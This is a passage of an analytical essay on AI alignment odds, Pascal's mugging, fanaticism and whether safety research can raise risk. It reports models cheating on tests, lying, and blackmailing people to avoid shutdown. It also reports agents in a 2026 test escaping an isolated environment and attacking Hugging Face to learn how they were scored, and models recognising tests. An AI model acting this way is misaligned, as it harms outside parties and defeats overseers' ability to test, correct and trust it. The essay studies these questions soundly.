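He considered three objections: AI might quickly surpass human ability before any of this happens, human-level ability might come with dangerous ambitions, and a few misaligned AIs could defeat many aligned ones. He thought each was less than 50% likely to be right. If each has a 40% chance of being right, and any one would be fatal, the chance that all three are wrong is 21.6% if they are independent and up to 60% if they tend to be right or wrong together.

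These aren't measurements, and Karnofsky admitted that his picture was vague and could fail in many ways. Being able to imagine a route to safety is weak evidence that people will take it. But he was arguing against near-certainty of doom, and near-certainty requires much more evidence than doubt. He also concluded that if the odds are somewhere in the middle, a little more research, security or public understanding can shift them a good deal, even without a major breakthrough.

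Part of the situation he described soon got worse, as he had guessed it might, when companies began to rely much more on reinforcement learning. This method strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so a model can learn to cheat if cheating scores well.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026) describes how Anthropic, where he works on alignment, dealt with that change. The first models trained with heavy reinforcement learning worried him. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most models of that generation would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike wrote an internal memo about his concerns in early 2025, which he says "didn't age well".

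Anthropic uses automated audits to measure progress on alignment. One AI is given a scenario and tries to provoke the model being tested into misbehaving. For example, the tested model might face a shutdown that it can prevent only by letting someone get hurt. Another AI then judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5.

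Anthropic used simple remedies to stop its models acting against the people they worked for. It made new training examples, new practice tasks and synthetic data for the system that assigns rewards. These worked, and from Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate of such behaviour in Anthropic's tests was essentially zero.

Anthropic found signs that its models had learned to recognise tests, which could explain their apparent improvement. It traced much of this recognition, in Opus 4.5, to one set of training data. After Anthropic removed that data, the model was both less aware of being tested and less misaligned, which suggests that the improvement was mostly real. Leike doesn't claim the same for other companies' models.

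A failure rate near zero in tests can still mean many failures in use. If 1,000 audits find no failures, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3,000 failures in every million similar situations. Real situations may also differ from those the auditor thought to test.

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania reports that METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also found that roughly 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them so that they could cheat.

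The agents were again cheating on a test, but this time the incident involved hundreds of agents and another company's computers. OpenAI had trained these agents, so the incident doesn't contradict Anthropic's measurements. It shows that a failure discovered at one company can still occur at another, and the survival model requires alignment to hold for whoever builds AGI.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned, with some problems, but treats the main task as unfinished. Leike is more hopeful. He says alignment "increasingly looks solvable", but he gives no probability and warns that it hasn't been solved yet.

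### From present models to superhuman ones

Current methods depend on people being able to read what a model did and tell whether it was good. Leike calls this "easy mode" and expects it to end when models do things that people can't follow. Anthropic spent much of 2025 on hard tasks whose answers are a matter of judgement but made little progress.

His plan is for people to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research, and more trustworthy, then let it work on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. Human researchers could check its work because it would be in their own field. By the end of 2025, Claude was writing nearly all of the team's research code and reading most of the test transcripts. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. The tools were a real help, but the poll also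 suggests that people were still doing most of the work that mattered.

One reader objected that copies of one model are less able to correct one another than human scientists are, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes while different human groups make different ones. If ten independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw, all ten will miss it about six times in a million, but if they share an identical blind spot, all ten will miss it 30% of the time. The reader added that people can't pick out the small judgements in research and check only those, because they run through every part of it, including what to plot and which result to follow up.

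*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* had earlier expressed doubt that using weaker AIs to align stronger ones would produce a clear answer. Researchers might have a method that seems to work but no way to be sure that it does. They would have to either gamble on a superhuman AI or persuade everyone to hold back.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks the difference between present and future systems matters more than any result obtained so far. In 2022 he argued that researchers can learn a lot from systems too weak to kill everyone, but that somebody will eventually run a system that could. He argued that alignment has to work on that first critical try, because nobody will be left to correct a fatal mistake.

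The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that Yudkowsky often slid from this claim to the much stronger claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from failures before the critical try. Christiano expected people to learn a great deal from experiments and ordinary trial and error. Sam Marks added that AIs may start deceiving people before they are good at it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith added that people might catch an AI attempting to take over and learn from the attempt.

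Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in 2026, using space probes to explain what he means by a mistake that nobody can correct. NASA's engineers knew they could not repair the Viking 1 lander in person, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, after the lander had spent six years on Mars, they sent an update to protect its battery, but the update was itself faulty. It overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the engineers never regained contact, so they could not send a correction.

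NASA lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve and collected during eleven months in zero gravity, then exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had learned a lot from earlier missions and tests on Earth, but no test had reproduced those conditions. Similarly, researchers may learn a great deal from weaker AIs but still not enough to align stronger ones.

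Testing can be very valuable even if the project will probably still fail. Suppose a design has twenty flaws, each with an independent 50% chance of being fatal. Its chance of success is about one in a million. If testing removes eighteen of the flaws, the chance rises to 25%. If testing removes all twenty but making the system more capable introduces ten new ones, the chance is about 0.1%.

Several commenters pointed out that the space probe examples don't show how likely success is. Having only one try doesn't make success unlikely. One commenter noted that each side in a war may have only one chance to win, and often one side does. Viking 1 had landed and worked for years before the update that ended its mission. Another commenter asked whether a misaligned AI would face the same difficulty on its first attempt at a takeover. It might, but that would help only if people noticed the failed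 attempt and prevented the next one.

Humanity could also face many critical tries. Suppose the first dangerous system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the second 5%, the third 3.3%, and so on. Humanity would have a 59% chance of getting through the first hundred, and that chance would keep falling very slowly towards zero as more systems were built. Long-term safety requires the risk from each new system to fall faster than that, or people to stop building new systems.

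Another commenter thought the answer depends on how alignment fails. An AI that secretly plans to seize power may leave no chance to recover, but one that cheats on its tasks usually will. The attack on Hugging Face was of the second kind, and it left investigators a large record to study. That supports Christiano's expectation that dangerous behaviour will appear before it is fatal. Yet *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The two views are compatible because instructive failures can still come too late for anyone to use the lesson.

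### Evidence that would move each side

A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argued that pessimists should already have changed their estimates. Many had expected powerful AI to pursue its goals ruthlessly, but today's models often behave more like people. Pessimists can answer that they were mainly worried about systems more capable than today's.

The more surprising the progress of 2025 was, the more it should change someone's estimate of the odds. Suppose a pessimist gives a 5% chance that present methods will carry over to far more capable AI. If such progress was 90% likely assuming the methods carry over, and 60% likely assuming they don't, the estimate should rise to only 7.3%. An observation that was 80% likely if they carry over and 10% likely if they don't would raise it from 5% to about 30%.

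Such an observation would have to involve a large jump in ability. Researchers could settle on a method using one generation of models, have pessimists write down the failures they expect, and then apply the method unchanged to a much more capable generation. An outside team could also train hidden aims into some models and check whether the usual audits find them. Leike says it would be fairly easy to make a malicious version of Claude that was just as clever, so models to test wouldn't be hard to get. If the audits kept finding the hidden aims even when the models were better than their human overseers at the task, that would weaken some of the strongest arguments on Yudkowsky's side.

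Optimists should lower their estimates if failures that companies thought they had fixed keep returning in more capable models, if good behaviour disappears when a model is confident that nobody is testing it, or if human experts find serious errors in alignment research that several AI reviewers approved. An AI caught working over a long period to escape control would be worse news than any amount of cheating on tests, though how bad would depend on whether people caught it early by a method they could expect to work again.

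## Does a tiny chance of an enormous benefit justify acting?

An action that raises the chance of an aligned AGI by one in a trillion saves only 0.0056 expected lives of people alive today. But many defenders of the small-chance argument also count future generations. If 10²³ people could live in the future, the same action saves 70 billion expected lives, and almost any chance above zero seems to justify almost any sacrifice. Many philosophers think this kind of reasoning must be flawed, but they have found it hard to identify the flaw.

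### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a rational person should try to believe in God. He reasoned that if God exists, believers gain eternal happiness, which is infinitely valuable, while every other outcome has a finite value. Believing therefore has an infinite expected value as long as the chance that God exists is above zero, and not believing has a finite one.

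Most critics of the wager attack its premises. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek, 2003) lists many of their objections. Denis Diderot pointed out that there may be more than one god to consider, and William James noted that God might not reward people who believe for mercenary reasons. Others find the idea of infinite value suspect.

The problem remains even if we reject infinite values. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a compact way to write huge numbers. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion layers. The stranger's number, with four arrows, is far larger still.

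In the usual formal versions of Occam's razor, a hypothesis is less probable the longer its description. But a few extra symbols can describe vastly more victims, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger, but he couldn't satisfactorily explain why paying was wrong.

One commenter argued that the possibilities cancel out, since refusing to pay might just as easily save the victims. Another answered that people carry out their threats slightly more often than chance, and with so many lives at stake, even a tiny imbalance determines the result.

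*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) uses a much smaller probability. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep any such promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected return is 100 happy days for the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

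The mugger names the reward after hearing Pascal's credence that he will deliver, so he can always promise enough. Pascal could protect himself by becoming more sceptical as the promise grows, as he does earlier when the offer is money and he doubts that the mugger even has 20,000 livres. But to be safe from every offer, Pascal's credence would have to fall at least as fast as the reward rises, and he has no obvious reason to think it should.

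### Why "nonzero" doesn't choose between actions

Hájek mainly objects that the original wager's conclusion doesn't follow even if every premise is true. Suppose someone tosses a coin and tries to believe in God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this plan has the same expected value as trying to believe outright. The same is true of a plan to believe only after winning the lottery. Even someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer has some chance of later becoming a believer, so going for the beer also has infinite expected value.

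If humanity's survival were infinitely valuable, alignment research would have infinite expected value, but so would campaigning for a halt or spending the day at the beach, provided humanity had some chance of surviving afterwards.

The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed breaking such ties by choosing the action most likely to win the prize. Hájek finds this rule plausible at first sight, but notes that Pascal never appeals to it. A defender of alignment research who uses the rule has to compare probabilities.

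The same comparison is necessary when the stakes are finite. Suppose research would raise humanity's chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points, and a campaign for a halt would raise it by one point at the same cost. If survival is equally valuable in both cases, the campaign is better whether that value is 8 billion lives or 10³⁰. Enormous stakes can justify spending more on survival, but they don't favour one way of achieving it over another.

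### The argument for fanaticism

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that any sure good, however great, is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently great one. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) gives the example of a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. The research might make it possible to run infinitely many blissful lives on such computers. Maximising expected value would favour the research even if the donation had only a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making it succeed.

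Most people are reluctant to accept that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit justifies acting, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* how hard this conclusion is to avoid. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and the chance of receiving them by 0.999.

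| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of receiving them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than one in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks like a good one, since ten times as much life seems well worth an extra 0.1% risk. But someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. There are three ways to respond:

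1. Accept that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism.
2. Refuse one of the trades, or a similar trade with even better terms. They call this timidity. It means that, at some point, no increase in the reward could make up for a slight increase in risk.
3. Deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

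The argument applies equally to lives saved, and it doesn't assume that people should maximise expected value. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set aside the third response, though they accept that the problems with the other two are a reason to take it more seriously.

### The price of refusing

Beckstead and Thomas argue that refusing a trade leads to strange conclusions in other cases, even though it may seem easier than giving up a sure year of life for almost nothing. For example, a timid theory might imply that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people, however large.

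We could replace the machine with one that saves 10,000 people but fails 1% of the time, in which case it saves 999. This is surely an improvement, because it probably saves ten times as many people and at worst one fewer. The next machine saves 100,000 people, or 998 if it fails. After 1,000 such improvements, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people if it works and nobody if it fails. The raffle now gives a 9.9% chance of saving an enormous number of people, which the timid theory implied could not be better than the original.

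Timid theories can also make a decision depend on remote events that it can't affect. Suppose there is an upper limit to how much value the universe can contain. If wonderful things happened in distant galaxies long ago, the total may already be close to that limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would then add almost no value. In a similar example from Wilkinson, which of two policies is better today might depend on the wellbeing of people in ancient Egypt.

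He also thinks that opponents of fanaticism must choose between inconsistency and an absurd sensitivity to small differences in probability. Suppose someone would give up saving one person for a one-in-a-million chance of saving some vast number, but wouldn't give up saving a billion people for the same chance of saving any number. Multiplying the numbers of people in the first choice by a billion then reverses their preference. If they would instead refuse the long shot even to save one person for certain, there must be a dividing line between one in a million and certainty. A chance just above that line of saving one person is at least as good as a chance just below it of saving everyone who will ever live.

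Accepting fanaticism also causes problems. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although the prize is always finite. Whatever the gambler wins, giving it up to play again has a higher expected value. By expected value, the gamble is therefore better than any prize it can produce. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has a problem of this kind unless it rejects an even more plausible principle.

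They also describe an advanced civilisation that can either build an excellent utopia or search for a way to create infinite value. Its people are nearly sure, correctly, that infinite value is impossible. If they are reckless, they will probably spend almost everything on the search and continue until they are completely certain it can't succeed. The crudest version of the small-chance argument would likewise keep alignment researchers working until they were completely certain of failure.

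Even people who reject fanaticism may find it hard to escape. Suppose someone has a 1% credence in a theory that sets no limit on the value of saving lives, and weighs rival moral theories as they would weigh uncertain facts. One percent of an unlimited quantity is still unlimited, so a big enough reward will always outweigh the other considerations. Beckstead and Thomas present this partly as an objection to weighing moral theories in that way.

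Wilkinson argues that we should put little trust in our sense that fanaticism is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who treats a 1% chance as zero. It is a weaker reason to distrust someone who ignores a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰, since ignoring a chance that small might be wise even if people do it for bad reasons.

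### Ignoring very small chances

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that people treat very small probabilities as zero. The naturalist Buffon later suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the day, which he ordinarily ignores. The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019) sets his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, low enough to allow most everyday precautions but still let him refuse Bostrom's mugger.

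Nicholas Smith (2014) argues that people may ignore probabilities slightly above zero. Any sensible decision theory lets people ignore outcomes whose probability is exactly zero. But nobody can calculate with infinite precision, so he thinks a rule for human beings must allow some margin of error around zero.

Wilkinson replies that the new rule would also need a margin of error. If people may ignore anything below one in a million, they may also ignore anything below two in a million, then three, and so on until they may ignore everything. Smith seems to prefer a margin that changes with the decision and, when there are finitely many outcomes, stays below the probability of the least likely one. People following that version wouldn't end up ignoring everything, but they would still hand Bostrom's mugger their wallet.

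Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over a long series of independent gambles because the results average out, but people live only once, and nobody lives long enough for gambles on extremely unlikely prizes to average out. Someone who took a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble every second for 80 years would have only about a 1-in-400,000 chance of ever winning.

Wilkinson finds this persuasive for people deciding what would be good for themselves. He argues that it is less persuasive for moral decisions, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people. If they all maximise expected value, enough of their long shots may succeed to make that a good policy.

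A fixed threshold also causes technical problems. A 50% chance of ten happy years consists of many slightly different ways those years could go, each with a tiny probability, so someone who ignored every outcome below the threshold could end up ignoring the whole prospect. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better rule, which uses the extreme best and worst results only to break ties, but it still has a sharp dividing line.

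The philosopher Petra Kosonen objects that people who discount small probabilities can lose money through a series of trades that each look sensible to them. Suppose a charity ignores chances below 1 in 10,000. It holds a ticket that gives a 1-in-6,000 chance of saving a million people if a coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise. Before the toss, the overall chance is 1 in 12,000, so the charity treats the ticket as worthless and pays a small fee to swap it for one that saves ten people if the coin lands heads.

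If the coin lands heads, the original ticket has a 1-in-6,000 chance of saving a million people, a chance the charity no longer ignores. That ticket is now worth about 167 expected lives, compared with ten for the one the charity holds, so it pays a second fee to swap back. It has then paid twice to hold the ticket it started with, and if the coin lands tails instead, it has paid once for nothing. The charity could avoid this by choosing a plan before the toss and keeping to it, but after heads it would then have to turn down an option it considers better.

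### Is alignment a Pascalian bet?

Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging, denies that work on AI risk is an example of it. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), he complains that people dismiss any argument with a huge payoff as a version of Pascal's wager. He argues that the wager fails because the probability is tiny and equally unlikely gods would reward the opposite choice, not because the payoff is huge. On this view, a chance of several percent isn't Pascalian, however much is at stake.

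In his later essay on being half-rational about Pascal's wager, Yudkowsky rejects multiplying tiny probabilities by huge stakes to justify work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He argues that if a project has only a tiny chance of affecting humanity's future, there should be another with a larger chance, and people should work on that one.

Other writers have also objected to the label "Pascal's mugging". *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* calls it a bastardisation to use the term for any argument with low odds and huge stakes. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* says the case for reducing existential risk is not fundamentally different from the case for voting.

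Very small chances can matter in ordinary life. Speyer, in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, estimates that a short car journey has about a one-in-100-million chance of a serious crash, yet wearing a seat belt is sensible. He says no major advocate of AI safety has claimed that the stakes are high enough to make the chance of AGI irrelevant. But he warns that the objection to Pascalian reasoning could also count against continuing the work. If humanity's chance of survival is now so small that people need logarithms to track it, then appeals to how wonderful survival would be are Pascalian too. He doubts that the odds are that bad, because so much is unknown.

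A several-percent chance of catastrophe would be an excellent reason to worry about AGI, but a reason to work on alignment has to come from the chance that the work helps. By 2022 Yudkowsky thought humanity's chance of survival was close to zero, so he can no longer defend the work by saying that its chance of success is several percent.

The survey evidence doesn't support odds as low as those in Pascal's mugging, and even the pessimistic figures used so far are much higher. The illustrative gain of 0.7 percentage points from research is a chance of about 1 in 143. The mugger also offers only his word, whereas researchers can test whether a method makes today's models behave better, even if they don't know how far the result will carry over to AGI.

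### The field's chance and one person's

The improvement of 0.7 percentage points comes from the whole field. If 10,000 researchers share it equally, each adds 7 in 10 million. People who think small probabilities should count for nothing could therefore judge the field's work differently from a single researcher's.

| Probability | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| The field's effect on survival | 1 in 143 |
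| Buffon's threshold | 1 in 10,000 |
| One researcher's equal share | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Monton's threshold | 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| Pascal's credence in the mugger's promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

If every researcher applied Buffon's threshold to their own work, all 10,000 would conclude that they were achieving nothing and leave, and humanity would lose 56 million expected lives. A moral rule seems poor if a group can cause a disaster even when each member follows it correctly. According to a summary of Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, she uses this kind of case to argue that discounting small probabilities doesn't defeat the case for caring about the distant future.

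Applying the threshold to groups avoids that result, but then someone has to decide which group counts. A researcher whose approach is useless still belongs to a field that achieves something, and shouldn't get credit for the field's 0.7 points. It makes more sense to group people whose contributions combine, as researchers' can when one finds a flaw in a method that another invented and a third can repair. A million people who give their wallets to the same mugger are no more likely to be rewarded than one person would be, because he either has magic powers or he doesn't.

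This also limits Wilkinson's reply to Monton. If a million people each take an independent one-in-a-million chance of saving a life, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds. Alignment researchers all depend on a single outcome, so adding up their efforts won't average out the result. Even together, the 10,000 have a 99.3% chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives. The case for their work is that a 0.7% chance isn't negligible when everyone's life is at stake.

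Someone who applied a threshold to the group would still need to judge individual careers. Each member's equal share of the gain is 5,600 expected lives, but the next person to join may add much less than that average. A person who wants to be confident of having helped somebody would do better as a doctor. Monton's argument defends that preference well, but it doesn't make the research less valuable to everyone else.

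### How large are the stakes?

Bostrom gave the classic case for astronomical stakes in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support about 10²³ biological humans, and vastly more people if human minds could run on computers. Every second of delay in settling space therefore prevents an enormous number of possible lives. Extinction would prevent far more, because the galaxies will last for billions of years. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

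Figures like these can make trivial actions look important. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. He appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action will affect it, so he needs no magic. According to a summary of Wilkinson's paper, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue for giving priority to the distant future, regard fanaticism as one of the strongest objections to their view.

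The philosopher David Thorstad argues, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), that people who think existential risk is high have less reason to believe in astronomical stakes. Avoiding one catastrophe doesn't secure the future if another is likely to follow. In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the value *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then:

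*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20%, the future is worth four centuries of value. Eliminating this century's risk, but not later risks, raises that to five. If *r* is 1%, doing the same raises the value from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, so in this model no reduction in this century's risk can be worth more than that.

The stakes are as high as Bostrom says only if the risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there. Thorstad thinks the case for expecting this is weak. Alignment work might do more than prevent a single disaster, because an aligned AGI might protect people from later ones. But alignment would then have to last through every new generation of machines, which Ellen and Landry think is impossible. The stakes would also be higher if later centuries were better settled or more valuable than this one,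 though continuing risk would still limit how long people enjoyed those gains.

Whether the small-chance argument still holds if extinction risk stays high after AGI depends on how small the chance is. Suppose humanity survives AGI but then faces a 20% risk of extinction every century. It would last four more centuries on average, which at today's rate of 13 billion births a century would add 52 billion people to the 8 billion alive now. Adding one in a trillion to humanity's chance of surviving AGI would then save only 0.06 expected lives, compared with 100 billion if the stakes were 10²³ people. The 0.7 percentage points added by the whole field would still save 420 million expected lives, and one researcher's equal share would save 42,000.

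## Can alignment work make a catastrophe more likely?

Alignment research affects how useful AI products are and how safe people believe them to be. If those effects make someone more likely to build AGI, a failed attempt at alignment could leave humanity worse off than no attempt. The small-chance argument omits this risk because it assumes that a failed attempt wastes effort at worst.

In the survival model, research that raised *a*, the chance that an AGI is aligned, from 5% to 6% increased humanity's chance of survival from 33.5% to 34.2%. If the same research also raises *b*, the chance that somebody builds an AGI, from 70% to 72%, the chance of survival falls to 32.3%, a loss of 94 million expected lives compared with the original 33.5%. A rise in *b* of about 0.74 percentage points would cancel the gain.

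Pessimists have the most to fear from this, because the lower *a* is, the more each rise in *b* costs.

Research can also do harm by bringing AGI sooner, even if someone would certainly have built it eventually. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI advances twice as fast, companies replace each generation of systems in half the time. Researchers then have half as long to use each generation for safety work before a more powerful one arrives, which lowers *a*.

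### How safety work could help the builders

Companies want AI that does what customers ask, and so do many alignment researchers. Progress on this goal makes AI easier to sell, and the revenue pays for larger models. Capability spillover can happen this way even if the research itself doesn't make any model more capable.

Alignment work can also give false assurance, even when it produces an informative test. Suppose an AGI design has a 5% chance of being aligned, and its nervous builders have a 40% chance of launching it. The chance that they launch a misaligned AGI is 38%. They then get a test that passes every aligned design and catches half of the misaligned ones. They scrap any design that fails, but have a 90% chance of launching one that passes. The chance of a misaligned launch rises to about 43%. A pass should have raised their confidence that the design was aligned only from 5%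 to 9.5%, but they treated it as much stronger evidence.

A company may also gain respectability from its safety team, whether or not the team's work would make an AGI safe. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe companies that present improvements in capability as progress on safety, especially when the public or regulators are watching. They add that people often count work as safety research because of who did it.

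Some people who feared AGI have financed the companies trying to build it. Ellen's 2023 account of the control problem lists a "seed grant" to DeepMind from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and a $30 million grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy. It also lists grants to Anthropic, including $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and further grants from Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

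The payment to OpenAI was a grant, and the others were investments. Open Philanthropy announced the grant in 2017 and said it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, whose board Karnofsky joined. Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and, according to Anthropic's announcements, led its $124 million round in 2021, in which Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, then the head of FTX, led Anthropic's $580 million round in 2022.

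The distinction makes little difference to *b*, because a company can buy computers with either kind of money. It matters more whether the companies would have found the money elsewhere, and whether the funders' influence made the companies safer. The list of payments isn't enough to answer either question.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), argue that safety measures can be dangerous even when they work as intended. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her climb. Giving it to her would be irresponsible, because the chalk will get her higher without preventing the fall, and she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

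Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

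The conclusion is that people shouldn't provide safety measures for AI. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

An optimist can reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, while destruction requires very little. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, a lapse would eventually occur, and the later it came, the more damage it would do.

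Others accept that a failure will come but hope to limit the damage, as a safety net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such measures could keep up with the danger, and expect that the measures would sometimes delay the failure until AI is more powerful. They are more favourable to measures like handles fixed to the rock, which make the climb safer and also let the climber slow her fall.

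The most serious replies concern more than the first failure. People might learn from it, AI might do enough good beforehand to justify the risk, or a larger disaster might be coming anyway. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and we can save only the village. It would be absurd to let the village be destroyed so that the first successful attack is smaller. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but they point out that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. They also suggest that AI that seems safe could attract more funding and bring the final catastrophe sooner.

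In a footnote, they say they aren't convinced by the small-chance argument. They compare a good outcome to a tiny bullseye surrounded by hazards, and expect the damage from missing it to grow faster than people's ability to hit it. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one alignment researcher conceded that their own methods were open to the paper's criticism.

The argument depends heavily on what people do after a small failure. Refusing the climber chalk may save her life if she breaks her ankle and gives up climbing, but it only adds an injury if she recovers and buys her own chalk. Companies have their own reasons to fix an AI that has killed thousands of people, so they might well return with a more reliable and more powerful system.

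Counting expected lives would favour letting the small disaster happen if it killed 10,000 people but lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 800,000. This is the small-chance argument in reverse, and it has the same weakness, which is that nobody can measure effects that small well enough to know whether the risk would go up or down. The disaster might instead raise the risk by leading governments to race for military AI.

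### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a good test case for these worries because alignment researchers helped develop it and OpenAI used it in ChatGPT. People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The first model then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly.

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017. He knew that people can't always judge whether an answer is good, but he wanted to make the basic method work so that researchers could then fix its weaknesses. He defended this decision in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that researchers learn more about a method's failures by building it than by predicting them, and that several more ambitious proposals use the same components.

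He thought the spillover was small because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their profits. He made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, which might have brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would have been more abrupt when they realised their mistake.

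One critic estimated that ChatGPT alone had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, and gave more credit for the success to ChatGPT's convenient design and easy access. He became more comfortable with the figure when the critic explained that it was a share of $200–500 billion in total AI investment. He then estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race.

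They also disagreed about how much RLHF had improved the product. Christiano had seen comparisons of two OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, that showed a real but modest difference. The critic pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently had not been trained with RLHF and behaved too badly to be a viable product. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly. Neither comparison settles the question, because the models may have differed in other ways.

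Even the critic's estimate doesn't make RLHF clearly harmful. If AGI arrives ten years after ChatGPT, a delay of 16 weeks would have given researchers about 3% more time. If progress on alignment is proportional to time, RLHF needed to make that decade's research only about 3% more productive to offset the loss. But this calculation leaves out the companies drawn into the race, which could make any agreement to slow down harder to reach.

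Another commenter restated Christiano's defence as a dilemma. If other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That seems right, but if he claims credit for giving alignment researchers an early start, he also has to accept responsibility for giving companies one.

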